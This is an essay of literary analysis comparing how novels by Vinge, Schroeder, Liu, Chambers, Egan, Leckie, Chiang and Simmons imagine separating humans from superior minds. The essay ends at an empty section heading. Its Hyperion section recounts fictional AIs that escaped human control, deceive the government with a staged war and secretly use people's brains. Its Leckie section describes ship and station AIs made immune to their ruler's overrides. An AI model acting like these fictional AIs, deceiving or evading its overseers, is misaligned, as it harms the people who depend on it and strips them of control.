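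The physics that keeps the Powers out also limits the people it protects. According to EBSCO, thinking beings become less intelligent as they approach the Depths. People in the Slow Zone can't build a thinking machine, and may never learn why. *A Finite Future* (2011) points out that the characters in Vinge's prequel, *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), think the Slow Zone is the whole universe. One of them, Pham Nuwen, dreams that there may be something more at the galaxy's core. Readers of the earlier book know that the core contains the Unthinking Depths.

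### The Blight and the Countermeasure

In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the humans of a civilization called Straumli Realm choose to leave the safety of the lower Zones and live high in the Beyond. They send researchers just over the border into the Transcend to open an ancient archive, which wakes the Blight, a hostile Power that had slept for five billion years, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. One ship escapes with a family, many children in cold sleep and a device called the Countermeasure. It lands at the bottom of the Beyond, on a planet of doglike creatures called Tines, whose small packs each form a single mind. Tines kill the parents, and the two children who are awake, Jefri and Johanna, end up with opposing sides in a local war.

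The Blight takes over Straumli Realm and then other civilizations, and controls their people. It also kills a Power called Old One. Old One had revived Pham from the wreck of his ship, thousands of years after the events of the prequel, and loads instructions into him before dying. Pham sets out for the Tines' planet with Ravna, a human librarian, and two Skroderiders, plantlike aliens who depend on wheeled machines for movement and short-term memory. On the way, fanatics who blame humans for the Blight destroy Ravna's home, Sjandra Kei.

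Pham and Ravna also learn that the Blight can seize control of any Skroderider, because it helped design the species and their machines. Skroderiders have traded peacefully throughout the Beyond for ages, unaware of this. The Blight can't think at the bottom of the Beyond, but it can use agents built to work there. It controls Greenstalk, one of the two Skroderiders on the ship, until Pham destroys her machine. The other, Blueshell, stays loyal and dies rescuing Jefri.

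With Pham guiding it, the Countermeasure first draws energy from the local sun, which goes dark, and pulls back the boundaries of the Zones. For a short time the planet has the physics of the upper Beyond or even the Transcend, so the Blight's fleet, about thirty light-years away, can arrive in five minutes instead of almost two days. Then the Slow Zone surges outward over the fleet and far beyond it. Survivors from Sjandra Kei have already destroyed the ships that could travel quickly without a faster-than-light drive, so the rest of the fleet now needs about a thousand years to reach the planet.

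The surge reaches up into the Transcend and smothers the Blight. The process kills Pham, but before he dies, the remains of Old One let him know that the memories he feared were false are real. Thousands of civilizations collapse when their ships and thinking machines stop working, and trillions of people die. EBSCO's summary, that a large piece of high civilization "has been set back for some period of time", is much too mild. When one reader complained online that the ending was too destructive, *Re: A Fire Upon the Deep ending* replied that anthills get squashed when men fight.

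The Blight would probably have enslaved or killed most of those who died anyway, so Pham's decision is easy to defend. But they had no say in it, and the Countermeasure could not spare the peaceful planets between it and the Blight. Ravna and the children are stranded in the Slow Zone, where remnants of the Blight still threaten them in the sequel, *The Children of the Sky* (2011).

### Whether somebody made the Zones

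The characters don't know whether the Zones are natural. Kirkus Reviews attributed them to "an unknown being or force", and *A Finite Future* also treats them as a partition that superhuman beings made for reasons the characters can only guess at.

The best evidence that somebody made the boundaries comes from Pham's last minutes. He says that something beyond the Powers designed the Countermeasure, and that something very far away has heard him and is coming. But he isn't sure whether he is signalling to anyone. The device may only have triggered an automatic reaction, as an insect bite makes skin swell. Even if somebody answered him, the scene shows only that somebody can move the boundaries, not that anybody made them.

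One of Vinge's working notes for this chapter includes a "notion that the Zones must be sentient". The note is unreliable evidence, because Vinge warns in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that his notes are often inconsistent and that later books may contradict them.

If somebody made the Zones and can move them, the Slow Zone is a preserve with an unknown guardian, and everyone in it depends on that guardian's plans. If the Zones are natural, people there are safe by luck, because they happen to live where it is hard for the Powers to reach them.

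### Candesce

Schroeder's *Sun of Suns* (2006) takes place in Virga, an enormous hollow sphere filled with air. There is no gravity, and nations float in the light of artificial suns. The largest, Candesce, burns at the centre. Its emissions stop advanced electronics from working, so people in Virga have guns and jet engines but no radar or computers. The emissions also keep out Artificial Nature, a realm of technology outside Virga that has escaped human control, because its machines fail inside the sphere too.

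Unlike Vinge's Zones, Candesce has a known key, which can shut off its suppression of technology. Chaison Fanning, an admiral from the nation of Slipstream, learns that a neighbour is secretly building a fleet. He needs radar to fight it in cloud and darkness, so he goes looking for the key. His expedition finds it and shuts off the suppression long enough for his ships to use radar and win.

Aubri Mahallan, the engineer who built the radar sets, comes from outside Virga, and Artificial Nature has sent her to leave the suppression off. She dies, and the suppression comes back on. Fanning wants an advantage in a local war, and in getting it he unintentionally opens his world to its worst enemy for a few hours.

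### Tech locks

In Schroeder's earlier novel *Lady of Mazes* (2005), people choose their own limits on technology. Livia Kodaly lives in Teven Coronal, an artificial ring-shaped world in space. According to Reactor, devices called tech locks confine nanotechnology and virtual reality to separate "manifolds", versions of reality that groups agree to share. Two people can stand side by side in different manifolds, and one may see the other as a tree.

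Schroeder's *The Tech Locks* explains the locks through Livia's companion Qiingi, who thinks that technologies come in families. Adopting one technology tends to bring in the rest of its family, along with a way of life. Qiingi's ancestors therefore mapped how all technologies depend on one another and built the locks, which can suppress any of them. A community tells the locks how it wants to live, and they keep out technologies that conflict with that.

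Suppose a village wants everyone to know their neighbours and grow their own food. Even a single tractor could undermine this, because it needs fuel, spare parts and money from crops sold to strangers, and one driver can do the work of twenty villagers. The locks would have all of these effects on their map and could stop the engine from running. Without the map, the village might not discover them until the twenty had left for the city.

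Schroeder objects to stories in which people have unlimited power only if they accept technological change. His example is *Singularity Sky*, where the Festival's gifts wipe out a way of life on Rochard's World. He thinks the right to choose one's technology is more basic than the right to vote, because "technology is legislation". A community that wants rapid progress can have that too, so he isn't arguing for a return to the land.

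His scheme leaves open who speaks for the community. The review in Strange Horizons notes that a society's technology reflects the values of its citizens, "or at least those with power". If village elders set the locks on everyone's behalf, a teenager who would like a tractor can't have one, even in secret. The locks could therefore be harsher than a law, depending largely on how easily she can move to another manifold.

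The locks can't stop everything outside Teven. According to Allbery, godlike AIs pursue their own agendas there. Invaders break down the barriers between the manifolds, and Livia, Qiingi and a friend named Aaron escape to look for help in the Archipelago, the much larger civilization outside. SFFWorld's *Lady of Mazes by Karl Schroeder* (2006) describes how the three become emotionally isolated and drift apart once they lose the locks and the customs of home. Livia later returns to fight the invaders.

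### The sophons

In Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* (2008), an enemy imposes the ceiling. The Trisolarans, aliens from a nearby star system, plan to take Earth, but their fleet needs more than four centuries to arrive. By then human weapons might be better than theirs. So they turn single protons into computers, called sophons, and send them ahead at almost the speed of light.

Physicists study matter by smashing particles together and measuring the debris. The sophons tamper with the accelerators so that the same experiment comes out differently each time, and nobody can build a theory on the results. Engineers can still improve what they already understand. In the sequel, *The Dark Forest* (2008), humanity spends two centuries building a war fleet, and a single small Trisolaran probe destroys nearly all of it.

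The sophons can see and hear everything on Earth but can't read thoughts, so Luo Ji, a sociologist, is able to prepare a threat in secret. In Liu's universe, civilizations destroy any other whose location they learn, because none can be sure that another is harmless. Luo Ji threatens to broadcast the location of the Trisolarans' home, which would also expose Earth, and the Trisolarans agree to a truce. His threat works without the new physics that the Trisolarans had stopped humans from discovering.

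The truce lasts until *Death's End* (2010), when Luo Ji hands control of the broadcast to Cheng Xin, an engineer. The Trisolarans attack at once, guessing correctly that she won't send it. They promise humanity Australia as a reservation, which discourages resistance, but once people have crowded in, they cut off the power that produces the food. A distant human starship then sends the broadcast, an unknown civilization destroys the Trisolarans' home, and their surviving fleets give up the invasion. But Earth is now in danger of the same kind of attack.

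### The black domain

One way for humanity to survive would be to prove that it can't hurt anyone. *Death's End* calls the method a black domain, a region in which light moves so slowly that nothing can get out. Liu sets the target for the solar system at 16.7 kilometres per second, the speed a spacecraft leaving the Earth needs to escape the Sun. If light can't go faster than that, no ship or weapon can either. (Real physics would be less tidy, since the Earth already circles the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second.)

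This would slow light to about 1/18,000 of its normal speed. Sunlight would take 104 days to reach the Earth instead of just over eight minutes. A processor that runs at three billion steps a second would manage about 167,000 if its pace depends on the speed of its signals. People inside would permanently lose the stars and most modern computing.

That loss makes the signal believable, because a civilization inside a black domain cannot attack its neighbours. A mere promise of peace would not be believable, since a dangerous civilization could broadcast one as easily as a harmless one. The neighbours can check from outside that the black domain exists, without knowing whether the people inside are peaceful.

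Humanity never builds a black domain. Lightspeed ships leave trails of slowed light, and enough trails would make one. But governments ban work on such ships because people hate the thought of a few escaping while everyone else stays to die. Thomas Wade, a former intelligence chief, develops a lightspeed engine illegally. Cheng refuses to let him go on, and he is executed. Decades later, an alien weapon collapses the solar system into two dimensions and kills nearly everyone. Cheng escapes with a friend on the only ship that has Wade's engine.

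She and another survivor, Guan Yifan, are later caught in a black domain that spreads over a distant star's whole system while they are flying between two of its planets. Almost 19 million years pass at their destination before they reach it. They take refuge in a small artificial universe, but return almost all its matter when they learn that the main universe needs that matter to be reborn.

### Who holds the switch

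| Limit | Who sets it | Who can lift it | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Zones | Unknown, perhaps nobody | Unknown, though the Countermeasure can get the boundaries moved | Everyone below the Transcend |
| Candesce | Virga's builders | Whoever has the key | The people of Virga |
| Tech locks | Each community | The same community | Its way of life |
| Sophons | The Trisolarans | The Trisolarans | The Trisolarans |
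| Black domain | The society inside | Nobody, once it is complete | That society and its neighbours |

A physical limit has one important advantage over a promise because a superintelligence can't exempt itself from it. Williamson's humanoids honored Sledge's exemption only until they judged that a higher rule applied, and the Trisolarans promised people a reservation but planned a famine there. The Blight can't get around the limits of the Slow Zone, whatever it wants and however well it argues.

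But the advantage shrinks if somebody can turn the limit off. Virga's safety depends on the judgement of whoever holds the key, and that person may turn the limit off to use radar. The sophons are a still weaker case, because the limit they impose is a Trisolaran policy carried out with protons, and people can only hope to make the Trisolarans want to end it.

In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* and in *Sun of Suns*, the limit is broken by people inside it, not by the powers outside. The Straumli researchers climb up to the Blight's archive, and Fanning switches off Candesce. So a physical limit can remove the need to trust a guardian, but it creates a need to trust everyone inside who can reach the boundary. That is difficult when there are billions of them and most don't know what the limit is for, or, as in *A Deepness in the Sky*, nobody knows that it exists.

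Physical limits also apply without exception. A guardian that had promised to hold back could still rescue a planet from a plague or spare a peaceful one in a war. The Countermeasure stopped the ventilation on harmless space stations as well as the Blight, because both depended on the same physics.

It also matters whether people chose the limit. A society that limits itself can weigh what it loses against what it fears, a chance humans did not have with the sophons. But people struggle to agree on a limit when the loss is large and the danger is distant, as Liu's humans found. A chosen limit also becomes an imposed one for people born later. Tech locks deal with this best, since each generation can in principle change the settings if it wants to live differently, but invaders or a bad government could try to change them too. No one can tamper with a finished black domain, so a child born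 there would be safe from her rulers' mistakes about the outside world, but she could never leave, even if every civilization her ancestors feared had long since died out.

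## Separation by agreement or departure

Becky Chambers, Greg Egan, Ann Leckie and Ted Chiang wrote about neighbours who could still meet but live apart, either because they agreed to or because one side left. Unlike a black domain, which separates neighbours permanently because nothing can cross its edge, these separations can be changed. People can fix them when they go wrong, but can also break them.

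### The Parting Promise

Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021) has the friendliest separation of the four. It is set on Panga, a moon where robots once staffed the factories. The book's opening pages, which Reactor published as *In a world where people have what they want*, describe factories that ran all twenty hours of Panga's day without one human worker, while people were desperate for jobs. Then the robots, which seemed no more complex than a pocket computer, became conscious, and nobody ever found out why. The humans invited them to join society as free citizens, but they politely declined. Their speaker, Floor-AB #921, explained that they had only ever known "a life of human design" and wanted to see wilderness that nobody had designed.

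The two sides then made the Parting Promise. According to Strange Horizons, the promise lets the robots return whenever and however they choose, but forbids humans to contact them first. People also use only half of the continent, leave the other half to nature and hardly touch the ocean.

Centuries later, a monk called Sibling Dex travels between villages, serving tea and listening to people's troubles. Dex is good at the work but restless, and follows an old road into the wilderness to look for a ruined hermitage where crickets may still live. On the way, Dex meets Splendid Speckled Mosscap, a robot that has volunteered to find out what humans need. They walk together to the hermitage, where Dex admits that a comfortable life and a useful job are not enough, and Mosscap answers that nobody needs a purpose to justify being alive. They decide to visit the human settlements together, and in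 the sequel, *A Prayer for the Crown-Shy* (2022), people give Mosscap many different answers to its question.

Mosscap and the other robots are not superintelligent. When they woke, humans may well have been stronger, since the speaker thanks the humans for not keeping the robots by force. The humans are therefore closer to being the guardians, and the wilderness is a sort of preserve for machines.

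Keeping the promise took a lot of work. The Frumious Consortium's *A Psalm for the Wild-Built by Becky Chambers* (2022) points out that people did not fight to keep their robot servants and completely reordered society to do without them. If they had still needed robot labour, someone would soon have gone into the forest to fetch the robots. Leckie's novel *Radiant Star* (2026) shows the danger of separation without preparation. According to Kirkus Reviews, its frozen planet begins to run out of food when a distant war destroys the gates its imports came through.

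The robots also limit themselves. They build new robots from the parts of old ones that have chosen to break down, so they don't need mines, and their numbers presumably can't grow much. Parents, teachers and rangers repeatedly tell people to stay on the trails, and most do. Publishers Weekly's review of *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* describes a zone where no human has set foot in centuries, though Strange Horizons mentions a few people who wandered in by accident and often did not return safely.

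The Strange Horizons review finds the near-total absence of coercion on Panga almost too easy, and asks what happens there when someone's discontent turns violent. The Parting Promise has the same weakness, because as far as the book shows, only their upbringing would stop a few hundred people from taking the metal in the old factories if they wanted it.

If the other party were a superintelligence, the promise would hardly be mutual. Humans could not refuse it entry or hold it to any terms, so in practice the promise would bind only them. Mosscap's question about what people need would also sound less charming. A robot that asks has to listen to the answer, whereas Williamson's humanoids were sure they already knew what people needed and had the power to provide it.

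### Fleshers, gleisners and citizens

Unlike the robots on Panga, the more powerful neighbours in Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997) have to choose between keeping away and saving lives.

By 2975 most people in the novel are citizens, software minds who live in polises, computer networks that run simulated worlds. Others are gleisners, software minds in humanoid robot bodies, who live mostly in the asteroid belt. People who still have biological bodies are called fleshers and live on Earth. Danny Reviews divides the fleshers into statics, who have tried to stay close to the ancestral form, and exuberants, who have used biotechnology to change themselves, sometimes drastically. The statics are roughly the novel's baseline humans.

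The gleisners seem to have agreed long ago to leave Earth to the fleshers. The citizens don't want it either, because they need very little. A complete polis is about ten centimetres long, and its citizens can have any landscape they like inside it. They think filling the galaxy with colonies is for bacteria. This makes them much safer neighbours than the minds that the refugees of *Accelerando* fled, which wanted every planet for its matter.

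A citizen can think roughly 800 times as fast as a flesher, so it is easy to lose touch. Yatima, a citizen grown from a digital seed without parents, visits Earth with a friend, Inoshiro. They borrow two abandoned gleisner bodies and walk to a settlement near the ruins of Atlanta. The people there, the Bridgers, alter their own minds a little at a time so that they can interpret between kinds of flesher who no longer understand each other. Two of them, Orlando Venetti and Liana Zabini, welcome the visitors. Yatima and Inoshiro then go home and do not return for twenty-one years, which could feel like almost 17,000 at a citizen's full speed.

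### Four days' warning

Yatima and Inoshiro return to the fleshers because Karpal, a gleisner astronomer on the Moon, discovers that two neutron stars are colliding seven million years earlier than expected. A burst of gamma rays will reach Earth within four days. A citizen running at full speed could think about it for nearly nine years in that time, but once Yatima and Inoshiro are back in robot bodies and talking to people in Atlanta, they have only four days, like the fleshers.

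The visitors tell a conference of fleshers to move into the polises, or at least to take shelter. In the move, known as the Introdus, swarms of virus-sized machines take a person's body apart and record the state of the brain while turning it into a crystalline computer. A paranoid diplomat from the statics stirs up the meeting, and many of the fleshers decide that the visitors have come to trick or force them into it. On his website, Egan sums up the response as "suspicion and disbelief".

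The fleshers are wrong, but their suspicion is reasonable. They are hearing about a disaster that accepted physics had ruled out, from people they hardly know, and the best remedy offered is to become like those people. Someone trying to trick people into emptying the Earth would say much the same. The citizens had considerately left the fleshers alone, but as a result they were strangers when they needed the fleshers to believe them. Starfleet's Prime Directive would create the same difficulty, because people who have never heard of other worlds can't judge a warning from one.

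Taking shelter required much less trust than uploading. A flesher who thought the warning had only a one in ten chance of being true would lose a few days underground if it was false, and might survive the burst if it was true. She could still sensibly refuse to upload, since she would probably be giving up her body for nothing. Shelter could not have saved anyone for long, because the burst ruined everything outside, but it would have kept more people alive until they could see that the warning was true. Rescuers who expect distrust should therefore start by suggesting precautions that people can sensibly take without believing them.

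### Those who refuse

The gamma rays destroy the atmosphere and set off a mass extinction. The polises and the gleisners survive because they had built their hardware to withstand cosmic radiation. Over the next few years, Yatima and other citizens and gleisners search for surviving fleshers, who are slowly suffocating, starving or dying of poison, and again offer to upload them. Those who still refuse can no longer survive on Earth. Liana is dead, but Orlando goes to a polis with the visitors from Konishi, Yatima's home. In Egan's summary, some lives are saved "but the Earth is ravaged".

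By this stage the fleshers know that the visitors told the truth, but their only alternative to uploading is death. The citizens are not coercing them by offering it, because they did not cause the disaster. Still, a flesher who valued her body enough to refuse the polises all her life has not changed her mind about them just because she is choking.

Uploading people by force before the burst arrived would have made the diplomat right. If the citizens were willing to take people's bodies whenever they judged the emergency serious enough, fleshers would have been living at their mercy all along, which non-domination is supposed to rule out. The argument for force is that someone who refuses because of a false rumour hasn't really weighed the offer, and that she would survive in a polis, even if she woke up furious. But some fleshers may believe that an upload is only a copy and that the person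 herself dies, and the citizens have no experiment that would prove them wrong.

A better policy would have started earlier. The polises had existed for about nine centuries and had stored copies of themselves around the solar system, but they apparently had no plan with the fleshers for a disaster on Earth. Although nobody could have predicted this particular burst, the polises and fleshers could have agreed beforehand on what evidence would count as a real warning and which fleshers would check it, and dug some shelters. The Bridgers, who spent their lives helping different kinds of minds understand each other, would have been well suited to advise them. Such an agreement would have interfered very little with the fleshers' lives.

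The deaths hurt Inoshiro so badly that ve (Egan's pronoun) adopts an outlook, a self-reinforcing set of beliefs that a citizen can install. This one makes the physical world stop mattering. Yatima tries to argue Inoshiro out of it and fails. This is worrying for the survivors, because they depend on the citizens' concern, and a citizen who finds that concern too painful can remove it in a moment.

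Yatima moves to Carter-Zimmerman, a polis devoted to physics, which sends a thousand copies of itself to the stars to learn why the collision came so early. The travellers eventually find a planet that older travellers subtly altered to carry a message. The message warns of a greater danger than the gamma rays, and the only escape leads out of the visible universe. Like the fleshers before them, the citizens have received a terrible warning from strangers and an offer of safety that means leaving everything behind, but they are much better equipped to check what they are told.

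### A treaty with the Presger

Yatima returns to Atlanta because the fleshers are people whose deaths matter. The Presger, in Leckie's novels about the Radch empire, did not always see humans that way. They are aliens rather than machines, and so far beyond humanity that no fleet can destroy them or even hold them off. In the chapters of *Ancillary Mercy* (2015) that Leckie posted as *Thank you for pre-ordering!*, the narrator, Breq, recalls that they used to tear apart human ships and humans "for sport". They stopped when they made a treaty.

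The treaty protects only the species that the Presger recognize as Significant. A species can't win that status by fighting, and Leckie gives no clear test for it. The Presger don't understand individuals as humans do, and they don't deal with nations or factions. So the Radch's treaty covers every human being, including the many peoples the Radch has conquered and those who have never accepted its rule. The treaty also includes two other species, the Geck and the Rrrrrr.

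Humans can't talk to the Presger directly, so they talk to Translators, whom the Presger created after dissecting humans to see how they worked. Translators look human but behave very oddly. One of them, Dlique, slips away from the governor's house on Athoek Station, and a soldier belonging to a warship shoots her on suspicion of vandalizing a wall. The governor keeps the body in a suspension pod and dreads the day the Presger ask about it. The next Translator to arrive introduces herself as Dlique, then says she must be Zeiat when she is told that Dlique is dead.

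The scene is funny, but humans can't tell whether the Presger regard the shooting as a murder, an accident or nothing at all. The treaty could hold for centuries while the two sides understand death differently, then fail over an incident humans thought was minor.

### The AIs' bid for Significance

Breq used to be a warship. The Radch's ships and stations have conscious AIs, and some of the ships also have ancillaries, human bodies whose own minds the Radch has wiped so that the AI can use them as extra hands. One faction of the Radch's ruler, Anaander Mianaai, destroyed Breq's ship, the *Justice of Toren*, and every one of its bodies but hers. (Anaander also lives in many bodies, and they are at war with each other.)

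In *Ancillary Mercy*, the faction of Anaander that hates Breq captures Athoek Station and executes members of its governing body on a live newsfeed. Breq, who has one loyal ship against four, allies with the station's AI and starts making it and other AIs immune to Anaander's overrides. She confronts Anaander in front of Zeiat and claims that AIs are a species separate from humanity and that the treaty protects them. Anaander withdraws. According to TV Tropes, the Radch does not dare attack the AIs until it knows whether that would break the treaty.

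The claim protects the AIs even before anyone has accepted it. Anaander may think the Presger are very unlikely to agree, but if they do, attacking the AIs could expose every human, including all of her, to the treatment that the treaty ended, and one rebellious station is not worth that risk. The AIs are safest while the Presger's answer remains uncertain.

Dreaming About Other Worlds' *Ancillary Mercy by Ann Leckie* (2015) gives Breq more credit than this account does, arguing that she wins because she pays attention to what the station and its poorer residents need, so they tell her things they don't bother to tell Anaander. The review also points out that people in this society can become raw material as soon as someone changes the definition of who counts. Sphene, an ancient ship that sides with Breq, has been buying frozen captives to use as new ancillaries. It sees nothing wrong with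 this because it does not consider anyone born outside the original Radch properly Radchaai. *The Politics of Justice* (2016), an essay on Tor.com, describes the trilogy as a long argument about personhood, power and "who gets to draw which lines". Breq's bid does not settle that argument, since she has only persuaded everyone to wait while the most dangerous party decides again where to draw the line.

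*Translation State* (2023) follows the treaty renegotiation that her bid sets off. Reet Hluid, who grew up in an adoptive human family, learns that he is descended from a missing Translator. The Translators want him back so that he can merge with Qven, a young Translator who will die without a partner. Both ask to count as human. According to SuperSummary, a committee of humans, Geck, Rrrrrr and AIs hears the case, so the AIs are judging someone else's status while their own is in dispute. One speaker cites a human who lived as a legal Geck, which suggests that a person's species is partly a matter of choice. A narrow definition of "human" would help the Radch's ambassador, who wants Reet handed over and, as Strange Horizons notes, wants the AIs shut out of the treaty.

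Dlar, a Translator, warns the committee that the Presger could kill everyone if they think the treaty has been broken. Then a protester stabs Dlar, and an armed ship threatens the building. The attackers belong to the Hikipi, a scattered people, many of whom believe the Radch invented the Presger to control other humans. The Presger would hold all of humanity responsible for the attack. The committee rules that Reet and Qven are human, and Qven opens a portal that lets security forces reach the ship. Reet and Qven then choose to merge after all, becoming one person with two bodies.

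The Presger are not machines, so the novels are no guide to what an artificial mind would want from people. Leckie also does not really explain what the Presger gain from the treaty. But a human would be in much the same position under any guardian that spares some kinds of being and not others. Her safety would depend on whether it spared her kind, and she could not change which kinds it spared. Under the Presger treaty, her safety also depends on every other human keeping it, including people who think the Presger are a hoax.

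### Human science after the metahumans

In "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a one-page story in the journal *Nature*, Chiang (2000) imagines what is left for human scientists once there are metahumans, who began as the children of ordinary people. He renamed the story "The Evolution of Human Science" when he collected it in 2002, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*.

The story is an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Metahumans now do the experiments and share their results by digital neural transfer (DNT), which human brains can't use. Journals tried printing translations for a while, but these puzzled even the most brilliant readers. Some scientists gave up, and the others turned to hermeneutics, the interpretation of work that metahumans have already done.

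Some human scientists study the translated papers, and recent experiments have confirmed one scholar's reading of a ten-year-old publication on genetics. Others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physical principles behind them rather than to make rival products. The newest method is to watch metahuman laboratories from a distance. The ExaCollider, a machine under the Gobi Desert, gives off neutrinos in a pattern nobody can explain. The scientists measure the neutrinos with a portable detector, another metahuman invention they do not understand.

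Critics in the story compare this to Native Americans researching how to smelt bronze when they could easily get steel tools from Europeans. The editor answers that the comparison would be better if humans and metahumans were competing, but that in an economy of abundance there is "no evidence of such competition", and humans are in no danger of assimilation or extinction. In *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, Herche and Kern give Chiang's fiction a postcolonial reading that connects the idea of science as a last uncharted frontier with colonial fantasies of progress. The human scientists in Chiang's story inherit that tradition, but find that metahumans have already explored the frontier.

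The 4 gravitons blog post *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) finds this kind of science "oddly familiar" because most scientists today already work with instruments they could not build and results they have to take from others. Understanding something for oneself is valuable even if someone else understood it earlier. The editor adds that humans may find uses that metahumans overlook, because metahumans tend to be unaware of human concerns.

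That last remark weakens the editor's reassurances. If metahumans don't notice what people care about, they could harm people without meaning to. The editor has seen no evidence of competition, but can't follow metahuman publications and doesn't know what the machine under the Gobi is for. Watching the machine may be the most useful thing human scientists do, though they could hardly stop the experiment if they learned it was dangerous.

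Adults cannot join the metahumans because the only way to become one is the Sugimoto gene therapy, which doctors must perform on an embryo before its nervous system starts to form. The parents of a metahuman child can then let the child use DNT and become incomprehensible to them, or forbid it, which for a metahuman is like growing up in a cell. Hardly any parents now choose the therapy.

The editor thinks that human culture will probably survive because people can't become metahumans. The editor also hopes that human researchers will discover a treatment that lets adults upgrade gradually, as a bridge between the two cultures. But such a treatment would remove the barrier that keeps human culture going. If 5 percent of the remaining adults took the treatment each year, fewer than 8 percent of the original group would be left after fifty years, even if nobody died. Those who left might be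 glad they did, but those who stayed would have fewer colleagues every year and eventually no journal.

Without the bridge, the arrangement lasts as long as people can accept a lower standing than they used to have. No one stops them from doing science. No one stopped Gay from playing the violin in Williamson's story either, but she gave it up because she could never match her teacher. Chiang's editor tries to prevent that kind of discouragement, ending with a reminder that the humans who invented the technologies that made metahumans possible "were no smarter than we". However, those inventors' success is why their successors have so little original work to do.

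## Concealed exploitation in Hyperion

In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* (1989) and *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), a civilization depends on machines it can't explain, and the AIs that supplied them secretly use people's brains for their own computing. Most of these people are comfortable, and for centuries nothing in their daily lives reveals this. The human scientists in Chiang's story also use a detector they can't explain, but the metahumans who invented it seem to want nothing in return.

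Simmons took the title from an unfinished poem by John Keats about gods who lose their place to their children. HiLobrow's *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (8)* (2024) reads the poem as a metaphor for humans and the godlike AIs they made.

### Life on both sides of a gate

The AIs belong to the TechnoCore, a machine civilization that left human control several centuries before the story begins. The split was peaceful, and the Core still helps the Hegemony of Man, a state of more than 200 planets. Its advisers give the Hegemony's government forecasts that are accurate for 98.9995 percent of human events up to two centuries ahead, according to Shmoop's *The TechnoCore*. Officially, the Core only advises the humans who make the decisions. Nobody in the government knows where the Core's machines are.

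The Core also supplies the farcasters, gates that let people step from one planet to another. Citizens use them for everyday travel. The poet Martin Silenus once had a house with gates for doors and thirty-eight rooms spread across thirty-six worlds, including a bathroom on a raft in the middle of an ocean. The gates also let whole planets specialize. Renaissance Vector is one enormous city, and TV Tropes notes that another planet, Renaissance Minor, grows its food.

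This gives the Core power over people without threatening anyone. When the first gate opened, people could have refused it and lost only a convenience. Then they took jobs on other planets and built cities where no food grew, so living without the gates became harder every year. Giving up the gates would now take a vote by the same people who would have to live without them. In Asher's Polity, AIs run similar gates, but everyone there knows that AIs are in charge.

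Ummon, one of the Core's AIs, openly describes this as enslavement through devices that people "could neither build nor understand". Auramo (2013), in *Liminal Monster and the Conflict Between Human and Machine*, points out that Ummon compares the gifts to the rifles and blankets that Europeans gave the Sioux. The Hegemony treats weaker peoples in much the same way. On the ocean planet Maui-Covenant, Merin blew up the first gate to keep the colonists out, but the Hegemony took the planet anyway. Merin's grandson, known only as the Consul, later works for the Hegemony while secretly trying to bring it down.

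### Three plans for humanity

Otero i Besolí (2024), in *Flesh, Steel and Uncertain Words*, calls the Core a hivemind that controls most aspects of the Hegemony. The control is real, but "hivemind" suggests more agreement than the Core has. Its AIs belong to three factions:

- The Stables want to go on living alongside humans.
- The Volatiles think that humans have become a danger or a burden, and want to wipe them out.
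- The Ultimates want to build the Ultimate Intelligence, a machine god that can predict everything. They will keep humans while the project needs them, and then let the new god decide what to do with them.

Whenever people pass through a gate, the Core steals the use of their brains as parts of an enormous computer, which the Ultimates need to create their god.

TV Tropes describes the result as a stalemate between "spare," "kill," and "don't kill right now". While it lasts, ordinary citizens see one polite adviser with one policy, but their lives depend on a disagreement they have never heard of. The stalemate could end if the Stables lost an argument or the Ultimates finished their work, even if no human had done anything to cause it.

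### How the secret comes out

The novels follow seven pilgrims to the planet Hyperion, which has no gate and which the Core can't predict. They come to petition the Shrike, a blade-covered metal creature from the future. One pilgrim, the detective Brawne Lamia, is there because of a client called Johnny, a copy of Keats's personality that the Core made and put in a human body. He hired her to find out who had tried to kill him. They fell in love, and he told her about the factions before attackers destroyed his body. She carries his mind in an implant.

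Meanwhile the Hegemony goes to war with the Ousters, humans who live in space and have adapted their bodies to it. Ouster fleets seem to attack the Hegemony's central worlds, an attack its commanders had thought impossible. The Core offers Meina Gladstone, the Hegemony's chief executive, a weapon that would kill every Ouster in the invading fleets. It would also kill other people, so the Core recommends sheltering them in the labyrinths, ancient tunnels under nine planets.

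Several sources expose the cover story at about the same time. The Consul visits the Ousters, who tell him that they are attacking only Hyperion. Admiral Lee's crew examines the body of a supposed Ouster from one of the other fleets, and it destroys itself the way the Core's artificial bodies do. Father Duré has seen a vision of the labyrinths packed with corpses. Ummon tells Lamia and Johnny about the Core's plans, then kills Johnny. A second copy of Keats, who has died and whose mind has entered the Core's network, tells Gladstone in a dream that the Core lives inside the farcaster system.

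Gladstone concludes that the Core has no more use for the Hegemony and plans to keep a few million people underground, using their brains for whatever computing it still needs. If the Hegemony has a hundred billion citizens (an invented but plausible number), five million survivors would be one person in 20,000.

### Gladstone closes the gates

Gladstone orders her fleets to destroy the whole network at once. General Morpurgo carries the Core's weapon into a gate as the network fails, so it explodes among the AIs that supplied it.

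Auramo quotes the passage about what happens to families. A parent who expected to get home from work an hour late will be eleven years late, because the only way back is by starship. Children at school or with a sitter will be adults before they see their parents again. Rich people look up from Gladstone's speech at relatives a few metres away, and a moment later the doors between them open onto nothing. Planets that imported their food have only what is in their warehouses. Faster-than-light messages stop soon afterwards, so people can't call each other. There are riots, and Gladstone lets a mob kill her as partial penance.

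She could hardly have warned anyone. The Core ran much of the network that would have carried the warning, and a month's notice would have given it time to attack. A slow withdrawal, with gardens and hospitals on every planet before the first gate closed, would have been far kinder, but nobody had started one while the gates seemed safe. The government could at least have required each planet to store a year's food without accusing the Core of anything, since the stores would have been useful even in an ordinary breakdown.

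Gladstone had an advantage that people under most superintelligences lack, because the gates stood in human space, where her warships could reach them. The Core had made the Hegemony depend on the network but had also moved into it, so destroying the network would harm both sides.

On Hyperion, Lamia frees Silenus from the tree of thorns on which the Shrike had impaled him, and she destroys the Shrike. The scholar Sol Weintraub, whose daughter has been growing younger every day, gives her to the Shrike when she is a newborn. The daughter's adult self brings the baby back from the future, and Weintraub leaves for that future to raise her. Lamia is pregnant by Johnny.

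### The parasite that raises the dead

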